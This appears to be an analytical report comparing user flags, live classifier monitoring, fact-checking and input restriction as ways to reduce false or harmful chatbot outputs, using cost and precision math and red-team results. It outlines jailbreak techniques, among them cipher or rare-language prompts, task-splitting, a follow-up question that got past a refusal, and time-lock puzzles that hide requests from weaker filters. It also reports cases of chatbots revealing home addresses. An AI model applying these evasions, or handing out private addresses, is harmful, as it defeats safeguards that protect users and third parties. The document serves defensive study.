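# Reducing False or Harmful AI Outputs: How the Main Options Compare

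## The four options and the three tests applied to them

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models, and people use them for homework, shopping, medical questions and much else. Companies train their models to be accurate and to decline certain requests, but some answers are still wrong or dangerous. A company that wants to reduce these errors and harms has four main options. It can pay users to report bad answers, monitor prompts and answers while people are chatting, run software that checks the claims in an answer, or restrict what goes into the model to begin with.

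These options are hard to compare, partly because they have different aims. The term "bad answer" covers two problems that overlap less than one might expect.

### False outputs and harmful outputs

A false output is an answer that states something untrue as fact, whether the model invented it or repeated it from a source. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute such errors to training and grading that reward a guess over "I don't know", as an exam does when a blank earns no marks. Other false outputs come from the model's sources. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where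 to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop.

A harmful output is an answer that helps someone do serious damage or hurts the person who reads it, whether or not it is true. A home address, for example, can be harmful even when it is correct. Dupré, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, describes how the news site Futurism gave the chatbot Grok the names of 33 private individuals. Ten queries immediately returned the person's correct, current address. These answers are dangerous because violent people have for decades used commercial address-search sites to find and attack their victims (Sherman, 2026, *Dear Chatbots*). They are an example of what Bostrom (2011), in *Information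 Hazards*, calls an information hazard, a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

A correct address can get someone killed and a wrong birthday usually harms nobody, but some answers are both false and harmful. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that the AI summaries above Google's search results had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, advice that experts called "really dangerous".

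Whether a false answer does harm depends a good deal on the reader. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) criticizes the usual classifications of model errors for comparing the text with a reference and ignoring the reader. These classifications give the same label to an error that the reader notices and discounts as to one that the reader acts on. Tone is also a poor warning sign. In the tests reported in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge.

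The two problems also differ in whether the user wants the answer stopped. Someone who receives a false answer usually wanted a true one and would welcome a correction, but someone who asks for a stranger's address in order to stalk them wants the address. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes preventing malfunction from preventing misuse. An option that needs the user's cooperation has a fair chance of preventing malfunction but very little chance of preventing misuse.

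### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose a patient types a question about what to eat with pancreatic cancer.

Input restriction acts first, by limiting which prompts the company accepts, who may send them, or what material it trains the model on. It mainly targets harmful output, turning away requests for dangerous help or keeping the model from learning how to give it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates filtering training data as effective against some dangerous capabilities, but also as expensive and prone to error at scale. The patient's question about diet would pass almost any prompt filter unless the company refused medical questions altogether.

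Live monitoring is the automatic checking of prompts and answers during a conversation, sometimes followed by human review. The usual tool is a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as "allowed" and "harmful", generally by giving it a score. When the classifier flags a message, the company can block it, log it or close the account. In some cases the company makes a police referral, which means passing a user's details or conversations to law enforcement without being asked. Live monitoring is also aimed mostly at harmful outputs, so a classifier trained to recognise bomb recipes will not flag a false claim about dietary fat. The boundary with input restriction is blurry, since both can use a classifier to score prompts. A classifier counts as live monitoring if it also checks the answers, and otherwise as input restriction.

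Automatic fact-checking works on the draft answer, before the patient sees it. Software judges whether a claim is true, for instance by comparing it with a reference text, or by asking the model related questions and looking for contradictions. This option targets false outputs, and is the only one of the four designed to catch the advice about fat before it does any damage. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, gives a working example. Every request to the model and every reply passes through a program called Guard. If a draft fails a check for safety or factual accuracy, Guard can send it back to the model for repair and check the new version before releasing it, or return a preset text instead. One program can therefore do both live monitoring and fact-checking.

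The last option is user flags, which are users' reports that a particular output is false or harmful. A bounty is money that the company pays for a report if it confirms the problem and the report falls within published rules. Flags can concern either kind of bad output, but someone has to notice it first, and the patient has little reason to doubt a fluent answer about food. Other people are unlikely to notice the problem either. Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) observe in *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* that a false rumour on social media eventually attracts fact-checkers, whereas a chatbot conversation is private. A flag also arrives too late to help the person who sends it, but it can improve the next patient's answer if the company acts on it.

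If a user instead asks for a private person's address, a fact-checker would pass the correct address. The user has no reason to flag it, and the person who lives there will probably never see the conversation. The remaining options are input restriction and live monitoring.

All four options are added to a model that already has some safety training. Developers have people rate a model's answers and train the model on the ratings. They also train it to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its own rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this training as a first line of defence and external safeguards as a second. What matters is therefore how much each option adds to a model that already refuses some requests and gets most facts right. That can be hard to see from outside. When Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for someone's home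 address, all of them declined at first, but a user cannot tell whether the refusal came from training or from a separate filter.

### Effectiveness, cost and user rights

Effectiveness is the share of bad outputs that an option prevents, including after users adapt. That last condition is hard to meet. Sherman got around Gemini's refusal with one more question. When asked where else one might find an address, Gemini named several people-search sites. Determined attackers write requests in cipher or in languages that are rare in the training data, or they split a dangerous task into harmless-looking steps. Bengio and colleagues report that in developers' own tests, attackers who get ten tries still succeed about half the time, even though success rates have been falling. A filter's score on prompts written by people who had never encountered it is therefore best read as an upper limit on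 its effectiveness.

Cost means computing, staff and delay. Every check on a prompt or answer uses computing power, and a check on the whole answer delays it until the check finishes. A repair loop like the one in *PLLuM* has the model write some answers twice. Human reviewers cost much more, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human oversight is often impractical in chat applications with millions of users. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safeguards for young people, concludes that human oversight can make up for unreliable automatic checks but shifts much of the time, expense and uncertainty onto teachers, caregivers and service providers.

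User rights include privacy, access to information and free expression. Privacy concerns who reads a conversation and what happens to it afterwards. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad monitoring with tools that trace how people use models could become surveillance of legitimate activity. People whose access to information and free expression are at risk include researchers who study dangerous behaviour in order to prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that account bans meant for malicious users can hinder this research.

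An important part of equal treatment is protecting speakers of different languages equally. Some researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data, so a safeguard that works in English may protect Swahili speakers less. Finally, companies should notify users when they act against them and let them appeal. A blunt refusal at least tells users that something has happened, while a silent rewrite, though perhaps more pleasant, leaves them unable to appeal because they don't know about the change.

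Wrongly withholding a good answer counts against an option under the rights test. It has to count in one of the tests, because a chatbot that refused every request would prevent all bad outputs and score perfectly on effectiveness.

### False positives, false negatives and thresholds

Every automatic check makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an acceptable prompt or answer that the check treats as bad, and a false negative is a bad one that it misses. Where a classifier gives a score, the company chooses a threshold, and scores above it trigger action. Lowering the threshold catches more bad prompts but also stops more good ones, and raising it does the opposite. Only a better classifier reduces both kinds of mistake.

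*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a language model on 720 harmful prompts, first without a filter and then behind a classifier called Jev, which rejected prompts scoring above 0.50 for harmfulness. The model answered 527 of the prompts (73.2%) without the filter and 17 (2.4%) with it. Jev missed 22 prompts, but the model's own training led it to refuse five of those. The filter also increased over-refusal, which means declining requests that should have been answered. In a separate set of 250 safe prompts, refusals rose from three without Jev to 27 (10.8%) with it.

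Neither figure carries over directly to ordinary use. The safe prompts came from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions worded to look dangerous, so most users would see fewer refusals. The harmful prompts came from fixed lists, which do not adapt. Because harmful prompts make up a small share of real traffic, even a modest false positive rate can make most alarms wrong.

How much a false positive hurts depends on what the system does after flagging something. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a set of safety tests in Southeast Asian languages, compared three methods: blocking the prompt with a fixed refusal, letting it through with a cautionary instruction to the model, and rewriting a harmful answer. Blocking made responses safer but significantly reduced the share of requests that got a real reply. The other two methods did best overall. A user whose innocent question is wrongly flagged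 gets no answer if the system blocks it, but may lose only some directness with the other methods.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish limits that hold for any product meeting its assumptions. For example, Kalai and colleagues prove that if a fifth of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training, even if every sentence in the text is true. This minimum does not measure how often a finished chatbot, with later training and other safeguards added, misleads people.

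Laboratory tests give the cleanest figures because researchers decide in advance which prompts are harmful and which claims are false, then measure performance on those. Bengio and colleagues add that companies release new models so quickly that it is hard to keep realistic testing up to date.

Only experiments with people can show whether readers notice errors and what they do about them, and the experiments must be designed to test this. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), an automatic filter screened each answer before participants saw it, and each answer had a "Report Content" button. The researchers received no reports. The filter may have removed everything worth reporting, or people may not press such buttons. To find out which, researchers would have to plant bad answers and count how many get reported.

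Programme records, such as counts of flags received, bounties paid or accounts closed, come from real use. But a company can only count what it has noticed, so its figures omit false negatives. It also chooses what to publish, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

A case report proves that something can happen and often shows how. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) retells the case of a 60-year-old who consulted ChatGPT, read that bromide could replace chloride, and ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital, with hallucinations and a blood level of bromide more than 200 times the normal maximum. We cannot judge from one case how common such harm is, and cases go out of date quickly. When Illingworth put the man's question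 to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake. Collections of cases have the further weakness that a rise in entries may only mean more journalists are looking. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, relies on press coverage.

Surveys record what people say they would accept, which may differ from what they tolerate once they find a service useful. Law shows what a company must do or what it could face in court, but even that is often unclear for AI answers. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) examines American law on defamation, wrongful death and speech that forms part of a crime, and finds many obstacles to holding anyone liable for what a model generates. Where users have a formal right of appeal, other evidence is needed to show whether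 they know about it and whether appeals ever succeed.

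## What theory predicts about filters and paid reports

Three quantities determine how much a company can trust its classifier's alarms. The base rate, b, is the share of prompts that are harmful. The detection rate, s, is the share of harmful prompts that set off an alarm, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of acceptable prompts that do.

### Why most alarms are false

A fraction bs of all prompts is harmful and sets off an alarm. A further fraction, (1 − b)f, is acceptable and sets one off anyway. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore

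precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million prompts a day, one in 10,000 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones. It catches 950 a day and misses 50. If the false-positive rate is 0.5%, it also raises about 50,000 false alarms, and precision is about 1.9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% leaves about 5,000 false alarms and lifts precision to about 16%, which still means that five alarms in six are wrong. (Both rates are illustrations, since measured ones depend heavily on the test prompts.)

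Human reviewers who spend two minutes on each alarm would need about 1,700 hours a day to check them all in the first case and about 200 in the second. With eight-hour shifts, that means roughly 210 reviewers for the first case and 25 for the second.

Raising the detection rate would barely improve precision. Even if the classifier caught every harmful prompt, precision at a false-alarm rate of f = 0.5% would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Precision reaches 50% when f falls to about b times s, which here is just under one false alarm per 10,000 acceptable prompts.

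The base rate is the hardest of the three quantities to learn, because a company only knows about the harmful prompts it has found. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, as the following figures show for a classifier that catches 95% of harmful prompts.

| Share of prompts that are harmful | Precision at f = 0.5% | Precision at f = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 66% | 95% |
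| 1 in 1,000 | 16% | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9% | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 1.9% |

The top row corresponds to a laboratory test with equal numbers of harmful and safe prompts. Even if more than 99% of a classifier's alarms are correct in that test, 98% of its alarms can be false once it is deployed.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same formula to software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. Even if the software catches both, one false alarm a day makes a third of the alarms false, and 100 false alarms a day bring precision down to 2%. Axelsson expected staff to ignore the alarms by then. No one had tested this on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most have lost faith in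 a device by the time half its alarms are false. So the 1,700 hours of review above are probably not worth spending, because people who see 50 false alarms for every real one stop reading carefully.

Suppose the reviewers do stay alert, confirming 90% of the real cases and only 5% of the false alarms. At the higher false-positive rate, they would confirm about 855 real cases and 2,500 false ones, so about three-quarters of the users whom the classifier flagged and a reviewer confirmed as harmful would be innocent. At the lower rate, a little under a quarter of them would be innocent.

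*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly because so many are false, but ignoring them makes the system useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies for responding. A chatbot company might similarly wait for further alarms on the same account before doing anything to its owner. Repeated alarms are strong evidence if false alarms are independent of each other, but often they aren't. A crime novelist, for example, will repeatedly set off the same classifier for the same innocent reason. False alarms also accumulate as a person sends more prompts. At f = 0.5%, someone who sends 20 harmless prompts a day sets off a false alarm every ten days on average, so a rule that closes accounts after three alarms would close that person's account in about a month.

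The same arithmetic is more favorable for automatic fact-checking, because false answers are much more common than requests for dangerous help. If one answer in 20 contained a false claim, and a checker caught 95% of those but also wrongly flagged 5% of the sound answers, half of the answers it flagged would contain a false claim. That precision is far better than that of the worse filter above, even though the checker's false-positive rate is ten times as high.

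### When to act on an alarm

A filter with low precision can still be worth having. Whether to act on an alarm that is probably wrong depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the harm is real, C_fp the cost of acting when it is not, and C_fn the cost of failing to act when it is. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_fp and doing nothing has an expected cost of pC_fn. Acting is the cheaper choice when pC_fn is greater than (1 − p)C_fp, which rearranges to

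p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general form of this rule and uses credit card purchases to show that acting against an unlikely danger can be rational. In the example, a bank loses $20 if it refuses a genuine purchase, because this annoys the customer, and gains $20 if it refuses a fraudulent one. It loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent purchase and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a genuine one. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 purchase when the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $50 purchase only when the chance is above 23%.

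A chatbot company can block an answer, ban an account or call the police, and a mistake does a different amount of harm in each case. A wrongly blocked user loses one answer and can rephrase the question. If wrongly blocking an answer does one unit of harm and letting a harmful one through does 99, the company should block any answer with more than a 1% probability of being harmful. Even the alarms with 1.9% precision would then justify blocking.

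A ban is much worse for an innocent user than a blocked answer, because the user may lose saved work and a service they depend on. Since the company has already blocked the answer, C_fn for a ban is only the extra harm the user would do by trying again. If a wrongful ban does 300 units of harm and leaving a malicious user's account open does 100, the threshold for a ban is 75%.

For a filter, p is the probability that a prompt breaks the company's rules, but for a police referral it is the probability that the prompt's author is about to hurt someone. The second probability is usually far lower, because a prompt can break the rules when its author isn't about to hurt anyone. A mistaken referral also does more harm than a mistake by the filter. Officers may come to an innocent person's door and strangers may read their private conversations, and no appeal can undo that.

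A high threshold for referrals is harder to defend when the harm in question is a murder, because C_fn is then enormous and the rule could favour calling the police at a probability of 1% or less. However, C_fn should only include harm that the call would prevent. If the police could stop one such attack in ten, C_fn shrinks tenfold. C_fp may also grow with the number of referrals, since each false one takes police time from other cases, and people who hear about them may stop telling a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts. These considerations support a threshold well above the one for blocking, though it should be lower for a specific and imminent threat to a named person than for a vague one.

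People often read Blackstone's maxim about letting ten guilty persons escape as meaning that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The rule then gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%, for a criminal conviction. The threshold for a referral can reasonably be lower, because a referral only starts an investigation.

The rule requires a probability, but a classifier's score usually isn't one, even if it runs from 0 to 1. Developers often train classifiers on sets with a far higher share of harmful prompts than real traffic contains. Elkan proves a formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes, assuming the mix of prompts within the harmful group and within the acceptable group stays the same. Suppose a score of 0.99 was an accurate probability when half the prompts were harmful. When one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the same score corresponds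 to a probability of about 1%, and a score of 0.9999 corresponds to 50%.

Nobody knows C_fn precisely either. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) notes that researchers often treat the threshold as fixed and known in areas where it is uncertain, from healthcare to criminal justice. It also distinguishes decisions where each case stands alone from those where a fixed number of places must go to the most pressing cases. Blocking an answer is the first kind, since it takes nothing away from other users, so a threshold based on costs suits it. Human review is the second kind. A team of 25 reviewers can read about 6,000 alarms a day, so the company should send it the 6,000 with the highest scores, and the threshold then depends on staffing.

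The company also decides whose harms to count. A firm that fears bad press for missing a killer, but doesn't pay the legal fees of innocent customers it refers, will ban and refer people at lower probabilities than a firm that counts both harms in full.

### What a paid reporter will send in

A bounty replaces the classifier with people, who decide for themselves which outputs to report. Suppose the company pays R for a report that it upholds and charges a penalty d for one that it rejects. Finding the problem and writing it up costs the reporter c in time and trouble. If the reporter thinks that the chance of being upheld is q, reporting pays when

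qR − (1 − q)d > c

or, equivalently, when q is greater than (c + d) / (R + d).

If the reward is $10 and the effort of reporting costs the user $1, reporting is profitable without a penalty whenever q, the chance that the company accepts the report, is above 0.1. A self-interested user will therefore send in reports that they expect the company to reject almost nine times in ten. A $5 penalty for rejected reports raises the cut-off to 0.4. For reports just above the cut-off, the company reads about 10 per bounty without the penalty and 2.5 with it.

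The penalty matters more as reports get cheaper to write. If a language model drafts the report and the effort cost drops to five cents, a report with no penalty is profitable on average whenever its chance of success is above 0.5%. With the $5 penalty, the cut-off falls only to 34%.

A flat penalty suppresses some of the most valuable reports because it deters reporters who have doubts, and their reports are not always bad. Reporters decide using their own estimate of q. A careless user who is always certain keeps reporting, while a careful user who sees a 30% chance that a chatbot has given a lethal drug dose says nothing. By the cost rule above, the company should want to hear about that dose even at a much lower probability, since reading a report is a much smaller burden for it than missing the error.

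The penalty also affects reporters unevenly. Newcomers don't know what the company's rules cover. Reports written in a language that the reviewers read badly are less likely to be upheld, even when they are equally good. People who can't easily spare $5 will be more cautious than those who can. If a reporter feels losses twice as strongly as gains, the cut-off with the penalty rises from 40% to 57%.

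Someone with a disposable account can send in bad reports and never pay the losses. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) discusses two ways to make reviewers pay. The organiser can collect a bond in advance or threaten to exclude anyone who doesn't pay. A bond would work against disposable accounts, but members of the public would have to put down a deposit before they could complain. Excluding people after a run of bad reports seems better suited to ordinary users, though it does little against those who can open new accounts for free.

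The model also helps explain other features of bounty schemes. If 20 people find the same flaw and only the first gets paid, each has about a 5% chance of the reward, which is too low to justify a dollar's effort. The company also decides which reports to pay for, and in the example, rejecting a report leaves it $15 better off than upholding it. Users who suspect that this influences its decisions will lower their estimate of q. Someone who has found a working jailbreak and wants to use it will report it only if the expected payment exceeds the value of keeping it secret.

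The prediction that nobody reports without pay is too pessimistic, however. Miller and colleagues cite a large sample of eBay transactions from 1999, more than half of which led to feedback, although the feedback benefited only other people. Some users will flag a bad answer because they want it fixed. Their satisfaction from helping offsets part of c, and a company may get more flags from them by making flagging quick than by paying.

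### Paying for honesty when nobody can check the answer

The discussion so far has assumed that the company can tell whether a report is right. Often it can't, or can do so only at great expense. For example, there is no answer key for whether a reply was condescending, or whether a technically correct paragraph about medicine would mislead a layperson. Economists have two methods of paying people for honest reports in such cases, both of which compare what different people report.

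The obvious scheme is to pay two readers when they agree. It fails when one verdict is much more common than the other. Miller and colleagues show this with an example about product reviews, which applies just as well to chatbots. Suppose half of a set of answers are sound and half are faulty. A sound answer looks fine to a reader 85% of the time and a faulty one 45% of the time. Anna reads an answer and thinks it looks wrong. She now puts the chance that it is faulty at 79%, but there is still a 54% chance that the next reader, Ben, will think it looks fine. If the company pays for agreement, Anna is more likely to be paid if she says it looks fine.

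Miller and colleagues' solution, the peer-prediction method, uses Anna's report to forecast Ben's. If she reports that the answer looks wrong, the company calculates a 54% chance that Ben will say "fine" and a 46% chance that he will say "wrong". If she reports that it looks fine, the forecast becomes 71% and 29%. The company then waits for Ben's report and scores Anna on the probability that the forecast gave it. Under one common scoring rule, the score is the natural logarithm of that probability. Anna's expected score is

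- 0.54 ln(0.54) + 0.46 ln(0.46) = −0.69 if she is honest
- 0.54 ln(0.71) + 0.46 ln(0.29) = −0.75 if she says "fine"

So Anna does better by telling the truth. The company can add a constant to every score so that nobody loses money, and multiply the scores to make careful reading worth the effort. Anna doesn't need to do any calculations.

Multiplying the scores makes Anna's payment depend heavily on luck. To make honesty worth even $1 to her, the company has to multiply the scores by about 15, and her payment for saying "fine" would then vary by more than $13 depending on Ben's opinion. Miller and colleagues suggest averaging the score over several other readers, or paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, so that people who dislike risk still have a reason to be honest.

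The method rests on strong assumptions. The company has to know how common faulty answers are and how often each kind of answer looks fine, and readers have to share those beliefs. A long history of ratings can supply the figures. Among answers of the same quality, one reader's impression must not help predict another's. Anna must also have no separate information about Ben's tastes. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a review panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal and may therefore shade a report towards their view.

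With Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, the company no longer has to know people's starting beliefs, though everyone must still start with the same ones. Each reader judges the answer and predicts what share of other readers will choose each option. A verdict earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted. The score for choosing option k is ln(x/y), where x is the share of readers who chose k and y is the geometric mean of the shares that readers predicted for it. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

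In Anna's example, a faulty answer looks wrong to 55% of a large group. Those readers predict that 46% of the group will say "wrong", and the others predict 29%. The geometric mean of all the predictions is about 37%. "Wrong" is more common than predicted, so it scores +0.38, while "fine" scores −0.30. The scoring works because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do, so an honest reader expects their own view to be underestimated. A minority view can also win. If 30% of readers object to an answer and the predictions average 15%, the objectors score +0.69.

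The truth serum needs many readers for each answer, whereas peer prediction needs only a few. Both methods require someone other than the user to read the conversation, so they are better suited to a panel that rates sampled or invented conversations than to flags from private chats.

Both are also open to collusion. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest, but there are other equilibria. Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms* gives the example of a group that agrees to report "blue" whatever its members see. Once each member expects the others to say "blue", saying it is the best reply. Deliberati thinks that one participant with a reputation for honesty can be enough to prevent this. That may be true in a classroom, but it seems less likely when thousands of strangers campaign to flag the same political answer.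 Miller and colleagues propose choosing the comparison reader at random after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and bringing in an outside expert when one appears. They also show how to balance the payments so that the readers as a group can't profit from a conspiracy, though a few might still profit at the expense of the rest.

Neither method corrects sincere mistakes. If nearly every reader believes the same myth about diet and cancer, they will honestly report that bad advice based on it looks fine, and the company will pay them for those reports.

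### Limits on filters weaker than the model

Better training can improve a classifier's detection rate and false-positive rate, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no amount of work will produce a good enough filter if the filter has much less computing power than the model. A revised version appeared at a conference as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

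The setting is close to ordinary practice. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), companies usually place a large model between two smaller ones, one that checks prompts and one that checks responses. The checkers are small to limit delay and cost. Ball and colleagues mention Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and note that the leading chatbots are far larger.

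Ball and colleagues' proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from the 1990s. These puzzles are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to open, even with many machines working at once. The proof shows that an attacker could hide a harmful request in such a puzzle, inside a prompt that resembles ordinary text. A model with enough computing power recovers the request and answers it, but a filter with too little to open the puzzle can't read the request or even detect that there is one.

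For these prompts, s and f are practically equal. The filter stops them about as often as it stops innocent ones, so an alarm doesn't help tell the two apart. The company can catch more of them only by rejecting more innocent prompts too.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles really are as hard to open as cryptographers believe.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough to hide among, and the filter has to let most of them through.
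- The filter may query the model during training but has no access to its internal workings when in use.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.

Ball and colleagues typically express the last condition as a power. If the model takes t steps, the filter takes t raised to some exponent below one. With an exponent of one half, for example, the filter takes a thousand steps when the model takes a million. This form of the theorem would not cover a filter that always used a tenth of the model's computing.

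They also prove only that such models exist. The model in the proof has a special mode in which it looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and follows the instructions it finds. Ball and colleagues concede in the 2025 version that this behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that a filter imposed from outside ought to work for any model, so one counterexample is enough. They add that apparently contrived weaknesses have become real attacks before, as when thieves took more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. Their argument is a good reason not to promise that a small filter will stop every attack, but it can't be used to estimate how many attacks a particular filter will miss on a particular chatbot.

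Ball and colleagues prove a related result for filters that check answers, and it holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. It applies when harm only becomes apparent later, in the world. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the firm away from certain kinds of client. They accept that a filter for answers is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise in the text. Rewriting suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them doesn't avoid the problem either, at least for the kinds of edit their proof covers.

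The theorem supports the claim that no external filter using much less computing than the model can guarantee safety against every attacker and for every model. This is narrower than Ball and colleagues' conclusion that companies must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. Most people who ask a chatbot for something dangerous don't know cryptography, and a small filter may well stop them. The proof also doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, which would roughly double the computing needed for each prompt, or one that reads the model's internal state while the model works on the hidden request. Nor does the theorem cover limits on who may use the model or on what it learns in training, because neither requires the company to recognise a harmful prompt when it arrives.

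## Laboratory tests of live monitoring

Experiments are needed to measure how many attacks a real filter stops and how many innocent users it also blocks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed experiments. It calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because the work starts from a set of written rules, or constitution.

### Building and running a classifier

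*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) begins with two lists in plain English. The first covers what the classifier should block, which in the chemical weapons version includes obtaining restricted chemicals, producing them and turning them into weapons. The second covers what it should allow, such as the chemistry of cooking, common medicines and high-school lab work. Adding examples from the second list improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%. A classifier that mistakes harmless chemistry for weapons work needs a very high threshold to keep its false positives down, and it then misses more real attacks.

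A language model without safety training then writes prompts and answers on the topics in both lists. Software creates more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. The researchers add harmless conversations from outside contractors, so they don't need real requests for weapons or their customers' chats. When a new danger appears, they can edit the lists and generate new examples.

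With this material they train two smaller language models. The first scores the prompt, and the second scores the answer as the main model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second model estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the answer stops if the estimate passes the threshold. By then the user has already seen the beginning. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, there were 117 cases where the second model acted only after harmful information had appeared.

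Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The company therefore largely chooses its false-positive rate, and the detection rate then depends on how good the classifier is.

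When a monitor raises an alarm, the system can block the exchange, pass it to a better classifier or a human reviewer, or have a less capable model answer. In one of its safeguard plans, Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers on conversations afterwards to find jailbreaks that the live ones missed, and it exempts some users from the filters.

### The first test

Sharma and colleagues tested two main systems, and it is easy to credit one with the other's results.

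The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered bounties and invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 took an active part. Participants were given ten dangerous questions and tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong. A language model graded each answer against the key facts in answers from an unguarded model. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score.

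The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions to the half-score standard, though nine answered more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. Some of the highest-scoring answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had learned to get higher scores with very long replies.

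This is an impressive defence, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could sell that.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the model. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with safety training alone. Adding the prompt classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and using both the prompt and answer classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The fall from 14% to 0.5% is the best available estimate of what monitoring adds to a model that already refuses some requests. A later version covering the same weapons did even better on these prompts and refused about 1.74% of traffic, but the participants never had a chance to attack it.

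The second system covered only chemical weapons. Software generated the test attacks, including 5,681 that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training. Safety training alone blocked 14% of the attacks, and adding the classifiers raised that to over 95%. The attacks couldn't adapt to the classifiers, so this result is weaker evidence than a test with human attackers would be.

The frequently cited figures for added refusals and running cost come from this second system. On 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points compared with the unguarded model. That is a net increase of only 19 conversations, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 points. Sharma and colleagues estimated from Anthropic's prices that the classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Nearly all of the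 extra cost came from processing prompts, which averaged about 19,300 tokens in their sample, compared with about 600 for answers.

The classifiers blocked chemistry users more often than the average over all users suggests. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, they blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for language models, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors, so some of these errors may disappear as the technology improves.

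### Reading the prompt and answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) presented the next version a year later in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They attacked the older design further and found a weakness in judging prompts and answers separately. "Use twice as much of the second one" could come from a cake recipe or from instructions for making a poison, and a classifier that is given only the answer can't distinguish the two. They replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the prompt. It needed 50% more computing than the two it replaced.

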